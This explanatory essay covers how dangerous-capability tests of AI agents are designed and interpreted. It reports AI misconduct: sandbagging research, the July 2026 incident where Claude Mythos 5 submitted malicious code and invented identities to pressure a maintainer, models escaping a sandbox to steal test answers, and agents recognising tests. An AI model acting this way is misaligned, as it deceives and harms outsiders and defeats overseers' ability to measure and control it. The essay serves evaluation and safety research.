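The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to tell good answers from bad ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but it did poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that could solve almost none of the problems. Reinforcement learning strengthens the behavior behind successful attempts, so it can't work if there are none. If a locked model solves one problem in 10,000, a round of 640 attempts, as used in one of the experiments, has only a 6% chance of including a success.

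Real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than these. Greenblatt and colleagues had recently trained their models to do the tasks well, which probably made the skill easier to recover. In a small side experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later. The method also reveals only abilities that some prompt could bring out, not what a model might do with better tools. And if a model becomes better than any person at a dangerous task, nobody can write examples that match its ability.

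### What people could extract and what deployment could unlock

Elicitation has two purposes that call for different evidence. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, calls them human-bounding and generalization-bounding. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a model might become if something in deployment triggers behavior that the test did not.

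The human bound is easier to assess because evaluators can check whether a red team, a group hired to play the attacker, has more labor and skill than the real attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outclass all the lone terrorists likely to try. The contractors could not match everyone who works on openly available models, but both they and the terrorists could read whatever those people publish.

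This comparison holds only until elicitation methods improve. When better scaffolds appear, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the test and restrict the model if the result is worse. A developer that has published the weights can repeat the test too, but cannot withdraw the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore recommends that developers do this elicitation before they release weights.

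A large red team gives much less assurance about the second bound. If a model behaves differently when working on a real company's code, contractors may never find the input that triggers the change, just as they would be unlikely to guess a password.

The most troubling version of this problem is sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. It may do this on dangerous tasks when it recognizes that it is being tested. Redwood argues that sandbagging would be hard to keep up, because a model that held back on only a few tasks would have an oddly uneven record, and one that held back on many would run into its developer's constant efforts to improve it. The argument is weaker for skills where nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood also doubted that the models of the time could sandbag so selectively, but that judgment predates the models of 2026.

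*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) measured how well people can detect hidden abilities. One team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities behind a password, and a second team tried to identify those models. Under time pressure, the second team classified one of the five correctly. Once it was allowed to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, but five models are too few to show that the team was worse than chance.

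Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. A cautious evaluator could therefore train every model this way and use the score it reaches afterward, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. A large improvement would not prove that it had, since models that are not sandbagging sometimes improve a lot too. The sandbagging models were imitations, built with a simple mechanism that suppressed their ability, and according to the paper, its methods may work differently on a model that learned to sandbag by itself.

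### Did developers try hard enough?

Critics have accused developers of stopping elicitation too early in their own tests. A 2024 forum post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommended giving models tools and many attempts, reading the records for spurious failures and, ideally, training on similar tasks. It described even the leading developers' published tests as using fairly basic elicitation. Greenblatt and colleagues criticized Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Their own results suggested that training on examples from a weaker model can leave much of a model's ability hidden.

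Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers, but it thought the resulting gap was small. Outside evaluators also had trouble, partly because they had little time. METR tested OpenAI's o1 models before their release that year and said it could not put a confident upper limit on their abilities. Many of the failures still looked fixable, and small changes to the scaffold had already raised performance substantially.

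OpenAI responds to this kind of criticism in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It says it tests with the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and says it watches for better techniques and tests again as needed. This answers the criticism in principle, but whether a particular test met this standard depends on details such as the token limit and the number of attempts.

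The gap may also be shrinking. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guessed that it has narrowed or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use so much reinforcement learning that training brings out most of what a model can easily do. This is plausible for tasks with checkable answers, and it fits METR's finding that post-training mattered far more than scaffolding. It is also consistent with AISI's results on tokens, because the commenter was comparing performance at the token budget used in training, and an evaluator who sets a lower limit can still create a large gap.

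### When evaluators get more than an attacker could

Testers can also elicit more from a model than a given attacker could. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model working alone scored 60.5% on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, while novices who could consult several models scored 42.2%. For threats from novices, the elicitation gap is therefore about −18 points. Most of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher, so some novices probably rejected correct answers.

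Users sometimes get better results from models than evaluators do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the assisted novices scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. The novices could work on a question for a long time and compare several models, whereas the evaluators asked each model directly, with no follow-up. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early, so the novices' lead may be partly an artifact.

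Expert evaluators have other advantages over most attackers. They may receive a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and they know how to build scaffolds and read an agent's records. Kapoor and colleagues favor letting people step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. Under its procedure, METR can go further and credit an agent with a task it didn't finish if the failure was spurious. The resulting score may accurately reflect what the agent could do for a skilled team that would fix the same problems, but it is too high for an amateur who wouldn't notice them.

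Kapoor and colleagues defend this kind of test as an early warning, because abilities that appear only under favorable conditions may soon become widespread. How soon depends on which advantage the evaluators had. An amateur can copy a published scaffold the same day, and 50 million tokens already cost only about $10. A version of the model without refusals is harder to get if the developer guards it well, so amateurs may need longer to match a score that depends on one.

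## Choosing the affordances for a dangerous-capability evaluation

An evaluator who tests a hacking agent has to decide whether the agent can use the internet, how much it can spend, which safeguards stay on and whether anyone will try to stop it. Each choice affects which attackers the test represents. A test without internet access, for example, represents the few attackers who lack it.

### Affordances as the thing to audit

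Early proposals for auditing AI relied mainly on the distinction between training and deployment. In a 2023 framework from the evaluation organization Apollo Research, Sharkey and colleagues argued that this distinction matters only because it roughly tracks affordances. A model in training may already have internet access, while a finished model in storage cannot do anything.

In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, extra affordances increase a system's contextual capabilities (what it can do now) and its reachable capabilities, but not its absolute capabilities. A system's affordances depend on how widely people use it, which tools and scaffolding connect it to the world, whether it acts on the world while it is still learning, and what guardrails it has. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any of these change, so a new plugin or a weaker filter would require an audit, as would a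 public release.

One approach is to treat prompts and databases as parts of the system. A model that cannot use a piece of hacking software may learn how from documentation in its prompt. Adding the documentation therefore changes the system's absolute capabilities, and the developer should retest the system.

Reachable capabilities are especially hard to bound because nobody can list everything an agent might obtain. Sharkey and colleagues warn that even a system that can only exchange text with researchers might persuade them to connect it to the internet.

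Developers can reduce this uncertainty with permissions, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes from affordances. For instance, if an agent needs a company's database, its operator can let it read the records but not change them.

### From a threat to a test

An evaluator can turn these ideas into a test in six steps:

1. Name the actor, the harm and the route from one to the other.
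2. List the information, tools, access, money, time and human help that the actor would have.
3. List the model's safeguards and the target's defenders.
4. Decide which of these to include, remove or vary.
5. Run paired conditions that differ in one respect.
6. Report every known difference between the test and deployment.

The first choice is the actor, because how dangerous a model is depends on who uses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares each actor to someone with a partly built ladder. Money, expertise, materials and staff are the rungs already in place, and AI may add some of the missing ones. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds little for someone without centrifuges. CSIS recommends identifying which bottleneck the model removes and measuring how that changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment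 or expertise involved.

Naming the actor also settles many arguments about what is fair to give the agent. The agent should get a folder of chosen files, which raised scores at PharmaCo, if the actor would have someone to choose them. The actor's money and time determine the token limit and the number of attempts. METR's elicitation procedure can then help the evaluator look for ability the test missed.

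The fourth step applies the rule for judging hints to every affordance. Evaluators should include whatever the actor has or could easily get, and leave out what only a laboratory would supply. If they are unsure whether the actor would have an affordance, or expect that to change while the model is in use, they should vary it in the test.

Testing every combination of affordances soon becomes expensive. Six affordances that can each be on or off give $2^6 = 64$ conditions. Ten runs per condition would cost about $107,500 in total, at $168 per run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. Changing one affordance at a time from a realistic starting condition needs only seven conditions and would cost about $11,800.

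Testing affordances one at a time can mislead when they work together. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time with neither a network map nor a stolen password, 15% with either one and 60% with both. Giving the map to an agent with neither raises its success rate by 5 percentage points, while taking the map from an agent with both lowers it by 45. An evaluator who started with neither item and added each one separately would conclude that neither mattered much. It is therefore better to start from the affordances available in the deployment of concern, and to test all four combinations of any two that seem likely to interact.

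Outside evaluators may not have enough access to run every condition they want. Some conditions require the model's weights, and others require a version without safeguards, which a developer may hesitate to share. The British defense think tank RUSI (2026) held workshops on this problem and drew up a matrix, with input from 39 experts, that matches types of access with their security risks.

The last step matters most when something goes wrong. AISI disclosed the router error on Zero Energy, so readers know not to treat that result as a break-in from outside.

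### One model in four deployments

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at hacking and is considering four ways to use it. The weights are the same each time, but the tests should differ:

| Deployment | Main actor of concern | Safeguards in the test | Access and effort | Who could intervene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public service | A criminal with an ordinary account | All on, with serious attempts to get around them | Public tools and a criminal's budget | The developer and the target's defenders |
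| Vetted customer's tool | A dishonest employee, or a thief with an employee's login | The reduced set the customer receives | The customer's code, network and passwords | The developer and the customer's security team |
| Openly released weights | Anyone who can run the model | None, plus fine-tuning | Any scaffold, as many tokens as the actor's computers allow | The target's defenders |
| Internal agent at the developer | The agent itself, or an intruder | Those the developer really uses internally | Source code, large computing budgets and other agents | The developer's monitors and staff |

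A test for the vetted customer should usually start inside a network, because a penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own systems, may already have a map of the network and an account on it.

The internal agent may cause harm without receiving a harmful request, for example by overstepping its permissions to complete an ordinary task for an engineer. The evaluator should therefore assign ordinary work, make some of it difficult, and record what the agent does when it gets stuck. This measures propensity as well as capability. Sharkey and colleagues consider propensity harder to measure because it requires a representative sample of situations.

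One kind of deployment can also become another. If someone steals the weights of a model offered as a public service, the model moves from the first row of the table to the third. Sharkey and colleagues expect this risk to grow with capability, because more capable models attract more thieves and may be better at copying themselves to other computers. A developer that tests only the first row is therefore also relying on its own security to keep the weights from getting out.

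### What a test without safeguards measures

Evaluators often disable safeguards, which suits some of these deployments better than others. Let $c$ be the chance that an attacker gets around the safeguards, $s$ the chance of success with the model's full help, and $s_0$ the chance with the attacker's other tools. The overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = c\,s + (1-c)\,s_0$$

If, hypothetically, $s$ were 60%, $s_0$ 5% and $c$ 10%, an attacker using the public service would succeed 10.5% of the time. A test without safeguards would give 60%, nearly six times that rate. It would also overstate the model's uplift tenfold, at 55 percentage points instead of 5.5.

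With open weights, $c$ is close to 1. Classifiers usually run as separate software on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the model can run it without them. Refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. The 60% may then be about right, though it could be too high for people who cannot afford to run the model for long, or too low for people who fine-tune it on hacking tasks.

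The developer of a public service still needs the test without safeguards to estimate $s$. Estimating $c$ takes a separate test, in which a red team tries to get past the safeguards with the time and skill of a real attacker. A refusal rate alone is not enough to estimate $c$, because an attacker can try repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of its safeguards, but if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten requests got through. However, a long attack requires many answers, and the developer may close the account before the attacker gets them.

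Averages also don't show how suddenly safeguards can fail. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and once somebody publishes one that works on most requests, everybody can use it. In the example, $c$ would jump from 10% to nearly 100%, and the chance of success from 10.5% to almost 60%. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method that produces general-purpose jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It makes sense to report the safeguards-off score as what could happen if the safeguards failed, next to an estimate of how likely they are to fail.

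### What regulators ask for and companies promise

The European Union has the most developed rules on test conditions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the underlying law, the AI Act, in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

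Developers who sign the Code agree to match the elicitation that relevant misusers could realistically achieve, and to match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including its scaffolding and tools. For a public service, these requirements can call for different tests. A determined criminal may get past safeguards that stop nearly every other user, so a developer that tested only the expected context would learn little about what such a criminal could do with the model.

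According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers under the Code should also use their models of how harm could happen to design evaluations. They must bring in independent evaluators unless they can show that the AI model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they cannot find anyone qualified.

American guidance places more emphasis on comparing a model with existing tools. CSIS describes NIST's misuse guidelines as taking a marginal-risk approach, which measures how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. This affects the control group more than the agent. If a free model can already do the same task, giving the control group only a search engine will exaggerate what the new model adds. When the US government arranged voluntary tests by CAISI, the NIST center that evaluates AI models, Cybersecurity Dive reported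 that it was still unclear what standards the center would use.

The leading companies have promised to look for a model's best performance. OpenAI promised to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, which gives $s$ for the first row of the table, and to add fine-tuning before releasing weights, which suits the third row. Anthropic's 2024 policy was to assume that attackers might get past the safeguards or steal the weights, and therefore to test without safeguards. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to give models suitable scaffolding so that tests would also cover systems people were likely to build with them.

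Even a good test does not determine what the developer will do about a bad result. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead. Companies do sometimes act voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it slowed Astra's release in August 2026 over the model's hacking ability. Sharkey and colleagues therefore went too far when they warned earlier that there is little point in testing without enforceable plans for acting on alarming results. But without such plans, the value of a test depends on the company's judgment at the time.

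### The July 2026 incident

Open internet access makes a hacking test more realistic, but it also connects the agent to people who are not part of the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened when AISI compared two cyber ranges across 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

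On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A review found that agents had taken 19 actions outside the task AISI had set, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

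The agent reached capabilities that nobody had planned to test. It did so through the internet access that AISI had given it for downloading tools, without escaping from anything.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. Open internet access made the test more realistic, but it also let the runs affect each other, which makes these rates hard to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those agents had affordances that AISI had not given them.

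AISI's own choices contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its intended scope. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people or misusing the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. But the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended.

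Some of this was foreseeable. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues listed unconstrained internet access as an example of an excessive affordance for a model in training. They also warned that drawing out dangerous abilities would become riskier as models improved, and called for risk assessments before such tests.

A closed environment would not have guaranteed safety either. A week before AISI's discovery, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test by exploiting an unknown flaw, then broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the test's answers. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models at OpenAI had begun coordinating and cheating weeks earlier, after researchers accidentally gave them impossible tasks. Impossible or apparently impossible tasks preceded both incidents, so checking that a task has a solution is a useful precaution that takes little effort.

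### Permissive tests and contained ones

AISI argues for permissive testing because attackers have internet access and sometimes get past safeguards, so a test without these conditions may miss what a model can do. It adds that such configurations were common in the field, and that its job is to find behavior like this before wider deployment.

The incident supports that argument only in part. It did reveal something important about Mythos 5, but AISI found the behavior through general security monitoring, three days after it began. The maintainer who stopped the malicious code had never agreed to take part in a test.

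A contained simulation can't hurt anyone outside it, so evaluators can let an agent carry out a harmful plan to the end. They can also reset everything between runs, which keeps one agent from helping the next. After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI used this approach in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often the models attacked people or projects outside the task. Another language model invented the results of every command, and the simulation had no connection to the internet.

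| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code outside the task | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

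The last column shows how containment can reduce a test's validity. A model that thinks no real people are involved may attack more readily than it would in deployment, in which case the test would overstate its propensity to attack. This makes Astra's 32% hard to interpret, though the attacks still broke the rules of its task.

A model that suspects researchers are testing its behavior may act with unusual care. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognizing the test.

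If a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, an overall attack rate of 1% means a rate of 10% in the other runs, which may be the ones that most resemble deployment. A model may also suspect a test without saying so in its recorded reasoning.

Open access does not solve this problem. During the real incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. To find out why, Järviniemi and colleagues reconstructed the situation in a simulation and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

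They call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue. They recommend that evaluators take harmful behavior seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 also said this when real people were involved. But rates of harmful behavior in a simulation may not carry over to deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of the reconstruction because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

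Hiding a test from a capable agent may not be practical. In an experiment described in April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on AISI's own research platform and tried to conceal where the agent was. The agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators.

Containment makes some tests less realistic than others, depending on how the agent would cause harm. Evaluators can test an attack on software by running the real program on a closed network, where the agent faces the same flaws as it would outside. But if the attack depends on deceiving people, evaluators have to replace those people with actors or other language models. Simulated shoppers and patients were poor guides to real ones, and there is little reason to expect simulated software maintainers to be much better.

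It therefore makes sense to contain capability tests by default and open them only when the question requires contact with the outside world. Even then, willing participants would be better than strangers. CSIS goes further, arguing that after the recent containment failures, safe tests should not try to reproduce sensitive real settings perfectly.

### How evaluators changed their tests

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On October 1, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing, having tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed the design of its tests. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which had been the default in its cyber ranges. AISI also promised more checks that agents can solve each task by the intended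 route. Later that month, AISI (2026) stated the principle behind this work, that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Developers made similar changes. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after incidents of its own. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* lists the new controls, which include explicit limits in the agent's instructions, checks that sandboxes are isolated, and monitors that can end a run before the agent takes an unauthorized action. After AISI and Irregular both told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of their tests, the company said it would review its procedures for outside testers, according to CyberScoop.

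SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its own AI agents uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If monitoring added the same overhead to a test, a computing budget that was enough for 120 runs would be enough for only 100.

The new controls also change what a test measures. A criminal would not tell an agent to leave outsiders alone, so an agent that obeys this instruction may give up a route that a criminal's agent would take. Automatic stops also affect the result, because a stopped run might have succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 20 runs, fails in 8 and triggers an automatic stop in 4, its success rate is 40% counting the stopped runs as failures, 50% excluding them and 60% counting them as successes. An evaluator can publish all three figures and then rebuild the stopped runs in a simulation, as AISI did with Mythos 5, to investigate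 what the agent would have done next.

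## Whether the errors overstate or understate risk

Automatic stops make an agent score lower than it would if a criminal were running it. The same test may also run without the model's safeguards, which makes the score higher than an ordinary user could achieve. Most tests of dangerous capabilities differ from real use in several such ways at once, so evaluators have to work out whether each difference raises or lowers the score before they can interpret it.

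Bengio and colleagues describe errors in both directions. They write that pre-release tests often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. They also warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models now more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them. Both statements can be true of the same model, since a typical user and a determined attacker get different results from it.

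### The direction of each error

In the table, "overstates" means that the test score is higher than the success rate the relevant actor would have in deployment.

| Condition in the test | Usual error | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra sensors | Overstates | The actor has the same readings, or the agent does no better with them |
| Files chosen by an expert | Overstates | The expert leaves out useful context, as in one task at PharmaCo |
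| Hints | Overstates | The actor has the hint too. If both groups in an uplift study get it, it can hide the model's help |
| No defenders | Overstates | Nobody is watching the real target either |
| Safeguards switched off | Overstates | The actor has downloaded or stolen the weights |
| Capped budget | Understates | The score has leveled off, or the actor could not afford more |
| Refusals | Understates | The actor could not get around them either |
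| Missing tools | Understates | The actor lacks them too, or the agent would have used them to look up the answer |
| Misconfigured tasks | Either | Impossible tasks lower a score, while a lenient scorer or an open router raises it |

Misconfigured tasks don't consistently overstate or understate risk, so evaluators have to find the fault before they can correct for it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in *τ*-Bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Agents were significantly more accurate on the other 26. They also seemed better at judging their own work, because some agents had been scored as overconfident on the faulty tasks when they were right.

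### Why opposite errors need not cancel

A test can overstate risk in one way and understate it in another, and the two errors need not cancel out. One example is ExploitGym, the test of writing exploits on which GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the test gives the agent a description of each flaw and disables the target's standard protections, which makes the task easier than many real attacks and so inflates the score. But the test's builders estimate that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws would let anyone run code on the target, and the impossible tasks lower the score. If OpenAI used the same tasks, and we take the midpoint of that estimate, Astra succeeded on roughly $42.4/65$, or 65%, of those that were possible. An evaluator can therefore correct for the impossible tasks, but nobody has measured how far the score would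 fall with the protections switched on, so there is no reason to think the two errors are the same size.

Errors that cancel for one model may not cancel for the next. Suppose an attack has two stages. In deployment, an agent finds the flaw 50% of the time and exploits it in 40% of those cases, so it succeeds 20% of the time overall. A test reveals the flaw but sets such a low token limit that the agent exploits it only 20% of the time. The test score is therefore also 20%, but it matches the real rate only by luck. A new model finds the flaw 90% of the time but is no better at exploiting it. Its real success rate is 36%, but its test score is still 20%.

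A test score can also be right on average but wrong for each group of companies. A score of 40% might match the average across all companies even though the true rate is 10% at the half with a security team and 70% at the half without one. Anyone who relied on that score would overestimate the risk to the first group and underestimate the risk to the second.

### When a failed try costs little

How much comfort to take from an unreliable agent depends on what its failures cost. Let $p$ be the chance that one try succeeds, and $d$ the chance that a failed try ends the operation, for instance because a security team notices it. If a try fails without ending the operation, which happens with probability $(1-p)(1-d)$, the attacker is back where they started. The chance of eventual success, $q$, is therefore

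$$q = p + (1-p)(1-d)\,q$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}$$

For $p = 0.3$, eventual success is certain if failures cost nothing and the attacker can keep trying. It falls to about 0.46 if half of all failures end the operation, and to 0.3 if the first failure always does. Lower success rates depend even more on $d$:

| Success per try | $d = 0$ | $d = 0.01$ | $d = 0.1$ | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 1$ |
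| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100% | 67% | 17% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 100% | 98% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{d} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If each failure becomes ten times less likely to end the operation, the attacker's odds of eventual success rise tenfold. An evaluator who has measured the success rate per attempt, $p$, as exactly 2%, but doesn't know the chance that a failure ends the operation, $d$, can conclude only that the probability of eventual success is between 2% and 100%. Most cyber ranges measure $p$ but leave out the defenders, who determine $d$.

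What ends the operation depends on the attacker. An extortion gang that loses access to one company can try another, so only arrest or running out of money stops it. But a spy who wants one laboratory's files may get only one chance.

Defenders can also lower $p$, because a failed try may show them what to fix. If each failure halves the chance that the next try succeeds, an attacker who starts at 30% has only a 49% chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited tries.

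The formula also assumes that every target is equally hard. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time against half of its targets and never against the rest, retries can raise its average success rate from 30% to only 50%, however many it gets. Such splits are common. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a forum post, notes that tasks with success rates below 10% are almost as common as tasks with rates between 10% and 90%. Evaluators can show how much a retry is likely to add by publishing success rates for each task.

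### When every try has to succeed

For a company that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision, unlike for an attacker, one bad mistake can outweigh many successes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models by this standard in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four versions of the same problem. They put each question to each of 18 models six times.

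The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on 16 tries, four for each version. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. These are the results for the best model, the worst one and one in between:

| | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
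| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If Astra's mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only about 70% of the time ($0.978^{16}$). It does much better because most of its mistakes fall on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time, which also means that retries hardly help it. Treating tries as independent can exaggerate both how much an attacker gains from repetition and how often a long series of steps will fail.

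Refusals and reasoning settings, both listed in the table of errors, affected these scores. Claude Opus 5.5 refused harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score on the 16-try measure by 4.4 points. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% at its high reasoning setting and 63.1% at its low one.

The scores don't carry over directly to ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their initial models had failed, so the models are probably more consistent on typical easy questions. Even people got only 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try. The models also had no tools. An agent with tools can check its answers, but it has more steps in which to go wrong.

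Inconsistency can make an agent more useful to an attacker but less useful to a company. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks with one that has a 60% chance of success on every task. If each agent gets four tries per task and failures carry no penalty, the first succeeds at least once on 60% of tasks and the second on 97%. If all four tries must succeed, the figures are 60% for the first and 13% for the second.

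### The case that tests overstate practical risk

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that tests exaggerate what AI will do in practice. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that the tasks easiest to score tend to be the least like professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but much of a lawyer's work involves judgments that reasonable people disagree on. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can do a task long before anyone can depend on it to. They expect adoption to take decades, and to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand their trials.

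One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input used to train it was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This input played the same role as the sensor in the Rubik's Cube. In testing, the tool could draw on the doctor's own diagnosis, which it would not have when a hospital needed a warning.

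Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, looked for the reliability gap in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced faults and checked whether the agents' confidence predicted their failures. They designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. Over two years, overall reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant.

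Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability ensures reliability only near perfect accuracy, and that harder tests will keep models below that level. Newer models have since improved quickly on easy questions. GPT-6 Astra failed the 16-try standard 16.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra failed it 7.6% of the time. But scores on this standard rise with accuracy, so the improvement doesn't show whether the newer model is steadier or simply knows more.

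Usage records also show that agents do less in practice than they are able to do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of these stretches rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. Of the actions by customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

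METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, had a time horizon of nearly five hours. The difference between that figure and those 45 minutes doesn't measure how much METR's test overstates ability, because METR's figure refers to a person's working time, while Anthropic timed the agent itself. METR's agents also worked without anyone interrupting them.

The usage data support Narayanan and Kapoor on the pace of adoption but are less reassuring about the future. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest stretches of work grew steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users' growing trust was part of the cause. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more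 than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention. But users can give an agent more freedom in this way without waiting for a better model. Anthropic later reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025.

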